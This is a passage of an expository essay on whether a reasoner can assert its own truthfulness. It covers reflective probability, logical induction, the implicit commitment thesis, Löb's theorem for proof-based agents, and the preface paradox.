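Field and Priest changed the logic so that a reasoner could keep its own truth predicate. A reasoner can instead keep classical logic and give up certainty, assigning every sentence a probability rather than printing some and leaving out others. In 2013 Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied this idea in a paper later called "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". According to the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain its own "subjective probability" function. The four proved that such a function can be right about its own values to within any margin of error, however small.

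### Coherent probabilities

Add to the language of arithmetic a symbol P, with axioms that make its values numbers from 0 to 1. The sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b then means that the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, which are always rational numbers here. Now let P also be a function that assigns a number to every sentence of this larger language. P(φ) is the number itself, and P(⌜φ⌝) is the expression for it inside the language. The function is *coherent* if it meets three conditions:

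- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- Tautologies have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0.
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

The draft paper did not list the condition about equivalent sentences. Readers of *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* noticed that they could not derive it from the other two conditions.

A coherent P corresponds to a random choice of a complete and consistent theory, where P(φ) is the probability that the theory contains φ. One can draw such a theory by going through all sentences in order, adding each sentence φ with its probability given the sentences chosen so far, and adding ¬φ otherwise. From here on, P must also give probability 1 to every theorem of PA, but it can give intermediate values to sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes.

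### The 30% sentence

Suppose that P has exact knowledge of itself, so that it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of the form a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b. Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), uses a sentence that causes trouble for such a P: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence W for which PA proves

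W ↔ P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3.

No value of P(W) is possible.

1. If P(W) = 0.29, then "P(⌜W⌝) = 0.29" has probability 1. This implies W, so P(W) = 1.
2. If P(W) = 0.31, then "P(⌜W⌝) = 0.31" has probability 1. This implies ¬W, so P(W) = 0.
3. If P(W) = 0.3, then "P(⌜W⌝) = 0.3" has probability 1. This also implies ¬W, so again P(W) = 0.

Every value below 0.3 fails like 0.29, and every value above it fails like 0.31. The authors therefore required only the following *reflection principle*, for all φ, a and b:

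If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The principle still rules out 0.29 and 0.31, because each lies in an open interval entirely on one side of 0.3. So P(W) must be 0.3. The sentence 0.2999 < P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3001 then has probability 1, and so does the same sentence with any narrower open interval around 0.3. But every such interval contains numbers below 0.3, so the principle does not determine whether P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3. That sentence is equivalent to W, so it has probability 0.3, and no contradiction follows. A reasoner with these probabilities is sure that its probability for W is almost exactly 30%, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is slightly less.

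A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement asked whether one could satisfy the principle trivially by giving probability 1 to every statement about P. Coherence prevents this, because "P(⌜W⌝) < 0.2" and "P(⌜W⌝) > 0.4" contradict each other and so can't both have probability 1. The principle also has a useful converse: if the sentence "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b" has positive probability, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b is true. Otherwise the principle would give probability 1 to a sentence placing P(⌜φ⌝) outside that range, and the original sentence would have probability 0. One of the paper's authors replied that he would have preferred exact statements, but that the loss was modest, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

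### Why such probabilities exist

For W alone, suppose that P(W) is x. Given that, W should have probability 1 if x is below 0.3 and probability 0 if x is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, the reflection principle allows any probability from 0 to 1. A graph of this second probability against x runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.3 and continues along the bottom. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, at height 0.3. With exact self-knowledge, the only probability allowed at 0.3 would be 0, so the graph would have no vertical part and would not meet the diagonal.

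The proof does this for all sentences at once. For each coherent P, let f(P) be the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to every sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b that is true of P. The reflection principle holds for P exactly if P belongs to f(P). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P does, given these conditions:

- *The space.* The coherent functions form a convex and compact set. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is a member. Compact means here that every sequence of members has a subsequence that converges to a member.
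- *Non-emptiness.* f(P) always has a member. To find one, let the symbol P stand for the function P, and give probability 1 to the sentences that are then true and 0 to the others.
- *Convexity.* If two functions give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.
- *Closure under limits.* Suppose that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), and that the Qₙ converge to Q. Then Q belongs to f(P). To see this, suppose a < P(φ) < b. Then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n, so these Qₙ give that sentence probability 1, and so does Q.

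The last condition would fail for closed intervals. The numbers 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on converge to 0.3, so "at least 0.3" is true of the limit but false of every number in the sequence.

### What such a reasoner cannot know

Yudkowsky noted that the proof does not show how to compute P. No program can compute, even approximately, a coherent P that gives probability 1 to the theorems of PA. Suppose one could. By the recursion theorem, there is a program D that estimates the probability of "D outputs 0" to within 1/4, then outputs 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If D outputs 0, PA proves that it does, so the probability is 1. The estimate is then at least 3/4, and D outputs 1. If D outputs 1, PA proves that it does not output 0, so the probability is 0. The estimate is then at most 1/4, and D outputs 0. Both cases are contradictory.

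The reflection principle also permits some false certainties. Let G now be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) were less than 1, the principle would require "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" to have probability 1. G would then have probability 1 too, because the two sentences are equivalent, which is a contradiction. So P(G) = 1, and "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" has probability 1 even though it is false. A reasoner that printed every sentence to which it assigned probability 1 would print this false sentence about itself.

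The reasoner would also print that P(⌜G⌝) is greater than 0.9, greater than 0.99 and so on. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this to show that a theory drawn at random according to P almost never describes an actual probability function. With probability 1, the theory contains "P(⌜G⌝) < 1" and all of those lower bounds, and no real number satisfies them all. This defect resembles the ω-inconsistency of the theory FS. The proof assumes that if infinitely many sentences each have probability 1, then with probability 1 they all hold together. If probabilities need only add up over finitely many cases, it is possible to distribute them over theories that describe actual probability functions.

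We would also like P to give high probability to R, a single sentence stating that the reflection principle holds for all φ, a and b. Let C be the sentence that P is coherent and gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA. Both sentences are true of P. But our proof that P(G) = 1 used only R and C and can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that R and C together imply P(⌜G⌝) = 1, which is equivalent to ¬G. Since G has probability 1, "R and C" has probability 0, although it is true.

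*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reports this result, which strengthens an earlier theorem that R and C could not both have probability 1. The post came from an attempt to give R a small positive probability and then strengthen the reasoner by conditioning on it. The plan failed because it is impossible to condition on a sentence with probability 0. The post also states, without proof, that P can give C probability 1 if P satisfies the reflection principle, and can give both R and C probability 1 if P does not.

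In the comments, readers asked whether R might be acceptable with a small error ε. Each instance of that weaker statement follows from the reflection principle, but one commenter recalled that Christiano had a proof that the general statement is impossible for small enough ε. A reply outlined a possible argument and asked someone to check it.

Formal systems that prove statements about probability face a similar obstacle. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* describes a system with the usual rules for finite probabilities and a further rule that allows it to infer, from a proof of φ, that φ has probability 1. All the system's theorems can be read as true, but no consistent extension of it that keeps this rule can prove that every sentence the extension proves has probability 1.

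1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D equivalent to "S proves D, and D does not have probability 1".
2. S proves ¬D, because D contradicts the general statement.
3. By the rule, S proves that ¬D has probability 1, so D has probability 0.
4. By the general statement again, S proves that it does not prove D.
5. A system that proves there is something it does not prove has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, S is inconsistent.

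So replacing "true" with "has probability 1" does not by itself let a reasoner assert the general claim.

### A computable reasoner

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues gave up coherence at any particular time so that a program could run their reasoner. On each day n, the reasoner assigns probabilities Pₙ to finitely many sentences and probability 0 to all others, while a separate program slowly lists the theorems of PA. Over time, the probabilities converge to a coherent limit that no program can compute.

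*Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.3 means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling each day. It exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without bound while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader computable in polynomial time can exploit it.

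"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm for constructing a logical inductor. Each day the algorithm combines many traders into one and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if trades change continuously with the price. This condition serves the same purpose as the open intervals in the 2013 result, because it prevents a trader from reacting to an arbitrarily small difference.

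Let Wₙ be a dated version of the 30% sentence, equivalent to "on day n, the reasoner's probability for this sentence is below 0.3". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(Wₙ) converges to 0.3. If the price were predictably lower, traders would buy shares that were about to pay $1, and if it were predictably higher, they would sell. The price therefore settles so close to 0.3 that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below. Each Wₙ is still either true or false, and anyone can check by computing that day's price. As n grows, the proportion of true sentences among W₁, …, Wₙ repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 30%.

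The same theorem shows why a logical inductor would do badly in Christiano's game if it printed every sentence it considered nearly certain, say those with a probability above 99%. If we replace 0.3 in Wₙ with 0.995, then from some day on the inductor prints each of these sentences on the day the sentence is about. But infinitely many of them are false, since otherwise the proportion of true ones would converge to 100%.

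### Trusting one's later estimates

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list twelve properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have. One is self-trust, which means the reasoner should expect its later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones. They designed logical inductors to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties follow from these two.

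To state the theorem about self-trust, take a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and a list of probabilities p₁, p₂, …, both easy enough to compute. For each day n choose a later day m, for example m = 2n. Let Eₙ[X] be the reasoner's expected value on day n for a quantity X, and let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Finally, let Sₙ be a gradual switch. It is 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at most pₙ, it is 1 if Pₘ(φₙ) exceeds pₙ by more than a small margin, and it rises steadily in between. Then

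Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Sₙ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Sₙ].

The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. When Eₙ[Sₙ] isn't close to zero, dividing both sides by it shows roughly that the present probability of φ, given that its later probability will be above p, is at least about p. For example, if the reasoner supposes that it will later think φ more than 95% likely, it gives φ a probability of at least about 95% under that supposition, even if it now considers φ improbable. The reasoner's present probability for φ also approximately equals its expected later probability.

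The theorem would be false with a sharp switch. Let φₙ be equivalent to "on day m, the reasoner's probability for this sentence is below 0.5". Given that the later probability will be 0.5 or more, φₙ is certainly false, so the reasoner should not defer to its later estimate. Given only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the reasoner's probability for φₙ is about 0.5. An exact rule of self-trust would require that the probability of φ, given that one's probability for φ is *a*, be *a*. This rule fails for the same reason. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* shows that adding it as an axiom makes even the paper's basic system inconsistent, although the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had thought the rule uncontroversial.

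Self-trust is a much weaker claim than "all my outputs are true". It compares the reasoner's present estimates with its later ones, and a reasoner that trusts a later estimate of 95% should still expect about one in twenty such sentences to be false. For p = 1 the inequality holds trivially, because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day, and "Logical Induction" says that its bounds on how fast the estimates improve are poor. The theorem describes a pattern in the reasoner's estimates, but does not show that the reasoner gives high probability to a general statement of its own reliability.

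The reasoner's estimates about consistency have the same gap between instances and the general statement. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But the probability of "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it.

### Plausibility arguments

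One might ask for something weaker than a numerical probability, such as a plausibility argument for each true sentence, which further reflection might overturn. In 2022 Aaronson reported, with Christiano's permission, that Gödel's construction applies here too. Let V be a program that accepts or rejects plausibility arguments, and let H be the sentence "V accepts no argument for the plausibility of this sentence". If H is true, it is a truth without an accepted plausibility argument. If H is false, V accepts an argument for H, and the existence of that argument refutes H.

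A false H would be fatal to a system of proofs, but plausibility arguments sometimes support false conclusions. A commenter, Joshua Zelinsky, gave an example from number theory, where a standard way of estimating how many solutions an equation has predicts infinitely many whole-number solutions for x³ + y³ = z³, which has only trivial ones. Aaronson therefore concluded only that the construction rules out some properties we might want V to have. Another commenter, Ernest Davis, found neither case surprising.

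Suppose that V accepts an argument for every true sentence. This requirement is easy to meet because, as Zelinsky pointed out, a program that accepts everything meets it. V must then accept an argument for H, since otherwise H would be true and V would accept no argument for it. This makes H false and ¬H true, so V accepts an argument for ¬H as well. H and ¬H together imply every sentence, so V must either find every sentence plausible or give up closure under logical consequence, meaning that it accepts no argument for some consequences of what it finds plausible.

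## Whether a reasoner should assert its own truthfulness

A program can print its own reflection schema and remain truthful, as long as it leaves out some of the consequences, but people disagree about whether it should. Some of Christiano's readers saw no point in such a program. Others have argued that anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its truth, or that an agent needs to trust its own reasoning before it can act.

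### Whether to print the consequences

Christiano described a program A that prints Con(A) but not everything that follows. Vladimir Nesov and another commenter asked why A should not be replaced by a closed system B with Con(A) as an axiom. B could even have an infinite series of consistency statements as axioms. One of them argued that a program probably prints a statement because the statement follows from some formal system, so printing everything else that follows from that system seems harmless.

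Suppose A is truthful. Then everything that follows from its output is true, including the sentence G that A itself must not print. Let B be a second program that runs A and prints every consequence of A's output. B is truthful and deductively closed, and it can print G without making it false, because G is about A. B therefore prints everything A prints, and also G.

But B no longer makes the assertion about itself. If A prints its own reflection schema, Out_A(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ, then B prints the same sentences, which are now claims about another program. The same is true of Con(A). By Halbach's argument against closed reasoners, B cannot consistently print the schema with Out_B in place of Out_A.

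If A is the program that prints the theorems of PA and its own reflection sentences, then B prints exactly the consequences of PA together with the reflection schema for the PA-printer.

1. PA proves that A prints every theorem of PA. So "if PA proves φ, then φ" follows from A's reflection sentence for φ.
2. Conversely, suppose φ is not one of A's reflection sentences. Then A prints φ only if PA proves φ, and PA can prove this too. So A's reflection sentence for φ follows from "if PA proves φ, then φ".
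3. If φ is itself one of A's reflection sentences, then A's reflection sentence for φ follows from φ, which is its second half. Since φ is shorter, repeating this step eventually leads back to line 2.

Closing A's output thus turns A's trust in itself into B's trust in the PA-printer. A programmer can then apply Christiano's method again by writing a program that prints B's theorems and its own reflection schema. Closing that program's output gives an even stronger system, which trusts B.

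Alan Turing studied sequences of this kind in 1939. Given a system S, let S₁ be S plus the reflection schema for S, let S₂ be S₁ plus the reflection schema for S₁, and so on. If the theorems of S are true, so are the theorems of every system in the sequence. Each system after S asserts the truthfulness of the one before it, and none asserts its own. The system S_ω combines all the finite stages, S_(ω+1) adds the reflection schema for S_ω, and the sequence continues along the ordinals.

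Turing proved that, for every true Π_1 sentence, some sequence of this kind has a system just after stage ω that proves the sentence. This doesn't overcome incompleteness, because many programs can describe stage ω, and his proof uses a description that is correct only if the sentence is true. One must therefore already know that the sentence is true to know that the description is correct. To avoid this problem, logicians usually continue the sequence along an ordering only if an earlier system has proved that the ordering never descends forever. According to Halbach, a sequence that starts from PA can then reach at least every stage below ε₀. If one adds a new truth symbol at each stage, the sequence extends to every stage below a much larger ordinal, Γ₀.

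So a player who only wants a long list of truths always has a reason to move to a stronger closed system, and never reaches a final one. Christiano did not deny this. He told the commenters that he meant the game to correct his intuitions about agents' beliefs.

One commenter suggested another use for withholding statements. An agent's theory should not imply its decision while the agent is still deciding, but the agent should know the decision once it has acted. One could model such an agent with a weak theory that gains a new axiom after each decision.

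A concern for truth alone cannot justify requiring A to print every consequence, because A would print a falsehood if it obeyed. The commenters' proposal avoids the falsehood by changing the speaker. That is a good way to win the game, but it does not show what A can print about itself.

### Whether accepting a theory means accepting its truth

Feferman gave a different reason for moving up Turing's sequence, writing in 1991 that the acceptability of the stronger systems is implicit in accepting the first. Philosophers now call this the *implicit commitment thesis*. In Halbach's formulation, a person who accepts a system S is committed to accepting statements that express the soundness of S, and can repeat this step into the transfinite. The commitment is implicit because these statements do not follow from S.

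The thesis is attractive because the alternative sounds incoherent. Someone who asserts every theorem of PA that comes up, and adds that PA may well prove falsehoods, seems to be withdrawing what they have just asserted.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) summarizes an argument for the thesis from two principles. "Invariance" means, roughly, that a trivial change in how one presents a theory does not change one's commitments. "Reflection" means, roughly, that whoever accepts a theory is committed to the truth of its axioms. Neither principle on its own has to lead beyond the theory. Together they do, because one trivially different way to present a theory is to count all its theorems as axioms. The result is that anyone who accepts PA is committed at least to *uniform reflection* for PA, which consists of the sentence

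∀x (PA proves φ(x) → φ(x))

for every formula φ(x). Uniform reflection allows one to pass from "PA proves φ(n) for every number n" to "φ(n) holds for every number n". The ordinary reflection schema does not.

The thesis needs some restrictions. In Dean's version, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is committed to further statements in the same language that the axioms do not settle. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is a counterexample because it settles every sentence of its language. The theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" raises another problem. It is consistent but contradicts its own consistency statement, so anyone who accepted it and followed the thesis would accept a contradiction. Dean therefore requires the theory to contain some arithmetic and to be ω-consistent. Halbach objects that people must be able to tell whether a theory meets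 these requirements, since otherwise they cannot make their implicit commitments explicit.

Philosophers also disagree about how someone could know that a theory is sound. Horsten argues that a person who uses Peano arithmetic (PA) may believe it is consistent without a proof, because using PA already presupposes its consistency. Halbach replies that soundness proofs matter because logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating rules of proof, and he would not accept Horsten's argument in place of a proof in a logic exam.

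He is more troubled by what he calls the overthinking objection. If the thesis is right, someone might accept a perfectly reasonable theory and thereby be committed to accepting every sentence whatever. His first example takes the clauses for "not", "and" and "for all" from the truth theory FS, which apply to all sentences of the language with T, and leaves out the two rules of FS. This theory is ω-consistent, proves no new sentences of arithmetic, and proves that every theorem of pure logic is true. Now reflect on it repeatedly:

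1. Add the statement that all theorems of the theory are true, then the statement that all theorems of the enlarged theory are true, and so on. At every finite stage, all the arithmetical theorems are true.
2. Combine these stages. For every theorem φ, the combined theory also proves that φ is true. By McGee's theorem, it therefore proves every sentence in a list of the form γ, "γ is true" and so on, and also proves that some sentence in this list is not true.
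3. Add the statement that all theorems of the combined theory are true. Then all the sentences in the list are true, which contradicts line 2.

Halbach's second example avoids truth symbols that apply to themselves. It has infinitely many truth symbols T₀, T₁, T₂, …, and each applies only to sentences whose truth symbols all have higher numbers, so the chain never ends. The theory's arithmetical theorems are all true, but the theory becomes inconsistent if one adds that everything provable from the axioms for T₁, T₂, … is true in the sense of T₀. Alexander's infinite chain of reasoners, in which each knows the next one's program and vouches for it, fails for a similar reason.

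A defender of the thesis can call these theories unreasonable, just as PA + "PA is inconsistent" is. But then we need a way to recognise an unreasonable theory other than by checking whether reflection on it leads to contradiction. Halbach thinks we cannot decide whether the objection succeeds without more examples and a sharper version of the thesis. In particular, he is looking for a natural theory that becomes inconsistent after many rounds of the ordinary reflection schema.

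He suspects that implicit commitment is a delusion. On his account, we accept PA, quickly accept a theory of truth for arithmetic as well, and informally prove that the theorems of PA are true. We then forget that we used the theory of truth and think our confidence came from accepting PA. If he is right, someone who accepts PA but has no notion of truth for its sentences is not committed to its soundness.

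Even if the thesis is correct, it does not imply that a program should assert its own truthfulness. A closed reasoner that follows the thesis moves up Turing's sequence, and the schema it adds at each step describes only what it printed before that step.

### What others can learn from the assertion

If a program prints its own reflection schema, or T_1, that is weak evidence that the program is truthful. The program that prints every sentence of the language also prints these, and a programmer can add them to an untruthful program as easily as to a truthful one. They support the program's truthfulness only to the extent that truthful programs are more likely to print them than untruthful ones.

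For some reasoners, asserting their own truthfulness is evidence against it. Suppose a reasoner A is deductively closed, contains PA and describes its own output in the usual way. If an observer sees Con(A), the statement that A is consistent, in A's output, the observer knows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem that A is inconsistent.

The assertion is of little use to the observer as a premise either. Suppose A has printed both φ and "if A prints φ, then φ". An observer who trusts A can already accept φ because A printed it, while one who doesn't trust A has no reason to accept the conditional, which A also printed. We concluded that Christiano's kind of reasoner is truthful because we knew its code and assumed that the theorems of PA are true, not because it said so.

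### Acting on proofs

The assertion would be more useful to the reasoner itself if it acted on its conclusions. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined this problem for an artificial agent that may take certain actions only after proving that they meet some condition. Weaver describes several versions. In each, a machine M reasons in a formal system S that contains PA, and may perform an action once it has proved a sentence φ.

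Suppose M builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. M then knows that S proves φ. But by Löb's theorem, S proves "if S proves φ, then φ" only if S proves φ. So M cannot infer φ from the report and has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows it will find no mistake. M can have the same difficulty with its own reasoning when it has a short proof that some proof of φ exists, but the proof of φ itself is astronomically long.

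The programmer can solve both problems by changing M's instructions, so that M may act if it has proved either φ or "S proves φ". M then relies on S without having to assert that the theorems of S are true. But there are two cases that these instructions don't cover:

- *Infinitely many conditions.* M may act only if φ(n) holds for every number n. It has proved that S proves φ(n) for every n. It still can't infer that φ(n) holds for every n, and no consistent system of this kind always permits that inference, because it would let the system prove its own consistency.
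- *An "or".* M has proved "φ, or S proves φ". Either half would permit the action, but M may be unable to prove either one separately.

The programmer also can't tell M to ignore the phrase "S proves" wherever it occurs. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0=1". Erasing "PA proves" from the quoted statement leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0=1", which is false.

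Weaver's solution is for M to reason in his system V and to treat "φ is assertible" as permission for whatever φ permits. V proves that all its theorems are assertible. So if M proves that V proves φ(n) for every n, it can conclude that each φ(n) is assertible, and then, by an axiom of V, that "φ(n) for every n" is assertible. If M proves "φ, or V proves φ", it can conclude that φ is assertible, because this follows in either case.

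V is reliable in this way for arithmetical sentences if its arithmetical axioms are true. M cannot prove this about itself. M follows the instructions because the programmer wrote them, and the programmer can have good reasons to trust V that M cannot reproduce.

Weaver's 2025 system brings back the rule that lets one infer φ after proving that φ is assertible, but still leaves out the implication "if φ is assertible, then φ". A reasoner that has only the rule can make these inferences without asserting that they always lead to a truth.

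### A dispute about trust

An online post argued that Löb's theorem creates no obstacle for agents that act on proofs. Whether a system's theorems are true depends on what its symbols refer to, and no system can establish this by manipulating the symbols. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason flawlessly from its rules and still draw false conclusions about the game. So an agent that acts on its proofs must already assume, outside its formal system, that what it proves is true. It can make the same assumption about proofs that other agents find in that system, and can therefore leave the proving to them.

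A critic asked how this would change the design of the agent. If the assumption "whatever L proves is true" affects what the agent does, one can write it down as an axiom. The agent then in effect reasons in a stronger system, L′. It can trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, including itself. The critic distinguished the principles that guide an agent's actions from those the agent would endorse if asked, and concluded from Gödel's theorem that a purely logical agent can never endorse all the principles that guide it.

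The author replied that both agents may use L′ as long as they accept only proofs in L from each other. The critic thought this amounted to making the assistant less capable. They also disagreed about what "trust" means. The author thought that any definition under which agents do not trust themselves must be a bad one. The critic used the word to mean a willingness to rely on another agent for important tasks, and said that if some agents fail to trust themselves in this sense, the fault lies with the agents. The critic later admitted insisting too rigidly on one definition.

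The two positions are compatible if they concern different tasks. An agent that may act on any proof in L, whoever found it, can use an assistant's finished proofs without any belief about L. But an agent that wants to build a successor that will act by itself may first have to prove that whatever the successor does will be acceptable. There are no finished proofs to check yet, so the agent needs to know that the successor's future theorems will be true. If the successor uses the same system, Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this in general. The author's proposal would solve this problem only if it came with a different rule for when the agent may build a successor.

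Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop the requirement of proof. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. They apply this definition to agents that maximise expected value, starting with an agent that chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. They assume that a plan's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to. For every plan in which the agent modifies itself, another plan leads to the same behaviour without the modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

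Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to rely on a decision it cannot yet predict. An agent that decides one step at a time does, and for this agent they need another assumption, that if a whole plan is at least as good as the agent's actual plan, each of its steps also looks at least as good as the agent's actual step. The agent then again has no strict preference for modifying itself. But they object that its self-trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, and they then try other assumptions. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because the agent does not have to prove anything, but its trust in itself is still a premise in this version.

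### Mistakes in a book

One of Christiano's critics doubted that people can be confident that everything they are confident about is true. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a case in which such confidence seems out of place. An author has checked every sentence of a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt still contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but the sentences of the book and the statement in the preface can't all be true.

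Suppose a book has 300 sentences, and its author is 99% sure of each. The author should expect about three mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that all 300 sentences are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the author can reasonably assert each sentence but refuse to assert their conjunction, even though it follows from them. This is a reason to give up deductive closure, and it doesn't depend on self-reference or Gödel's theorems.

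Suppose a fallible reasoner prints 300 Σ_n sentences of arithmetic, each with 99% confidence. For each printed sentence φ, the reflection sentence "if I print φ, then φ" follows from φ, so it is at least as probable as φ. The reasoner can therefore print all 300 reflection sentences by its own 99% standard. But T_n, the claim that every Σ_n sentence it prints is true, has a probability of only about 5%.

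This reasoner is modest in a different way from the reasoners in Löb's theorem. Smullyan's modest reasoner believes "if I believe p, then p" only when it believes p. Ahrenbach considers whether a logic of knowledge could allow this kind of modesty by giving up factivity, the principle that knowledge implies truth. An agent would then know "if I know p, then p" only when she knows p. He leaves this for future work because denying factivity would require a strong philosophical defence. The book's author accepts "if I wrote it, then it is true" for any particular sentence in the book, and doubts only the general claim that everything in it is true.

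Whether the fallible reasoner should print T_n depends on the penalty for a mistake. In Christiano's game, the reasoner loses if it prints a single falsehood. If any of the 300 sentences is false, it has lost anyway, and printing T_n makes no difference. If they are all true, T_n is also true, so printing it adds another truth. The reasoner should therefore print T_n even though it's about 95% sure that T_n is false.

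A reasoner that prints the preface, ¬T_n, loses the game whether or not ¬T_n is true. If it is true, one of the 300 sentences is false, and if it is false, the reasoner has printed a falsehood.

The advice changes if the reasoner gains a point for each truth and loses a point for each falsehood. Each of the 300 sentences gains 0.98 points on average. Printing T_n loses 0.9 points on average, and printing ¬T_n gains 0.9. If the goal is for most of its statements to be true, the reasoner should print the preface, ¬T_n.

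Every player of Christiano's game has a reason to print T_n, however unreliable the player is, so an observer can't use T_n to judge how good a player is. Under the other scoring rule, a reasoner gains by printing T_n only if it thinks T_n is more likely true than false. An observer who sees T_n can then infer that the reasoner is at least that confident, though its confidence may be misplaced.

A reasoner can also make T_n probable by becoming stricter with each sentence. If the probability of error is at most 1/200 for its first sentence, 1/400 for the second, 1/800 for the third and so on, then the probability of at least one error is at most 1/100, even if it never stops outputting sentences.

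The PA-printer doesn't need to become stricter, because its errors would have a common source. If PA's axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and the program has no bug, then everything it prints is true. Someone who is 99.9% sure that all three conditions hold should be at least 99.9% sure of T_n for the PA-printer, for every n, even though it prints infinitely many sentences.
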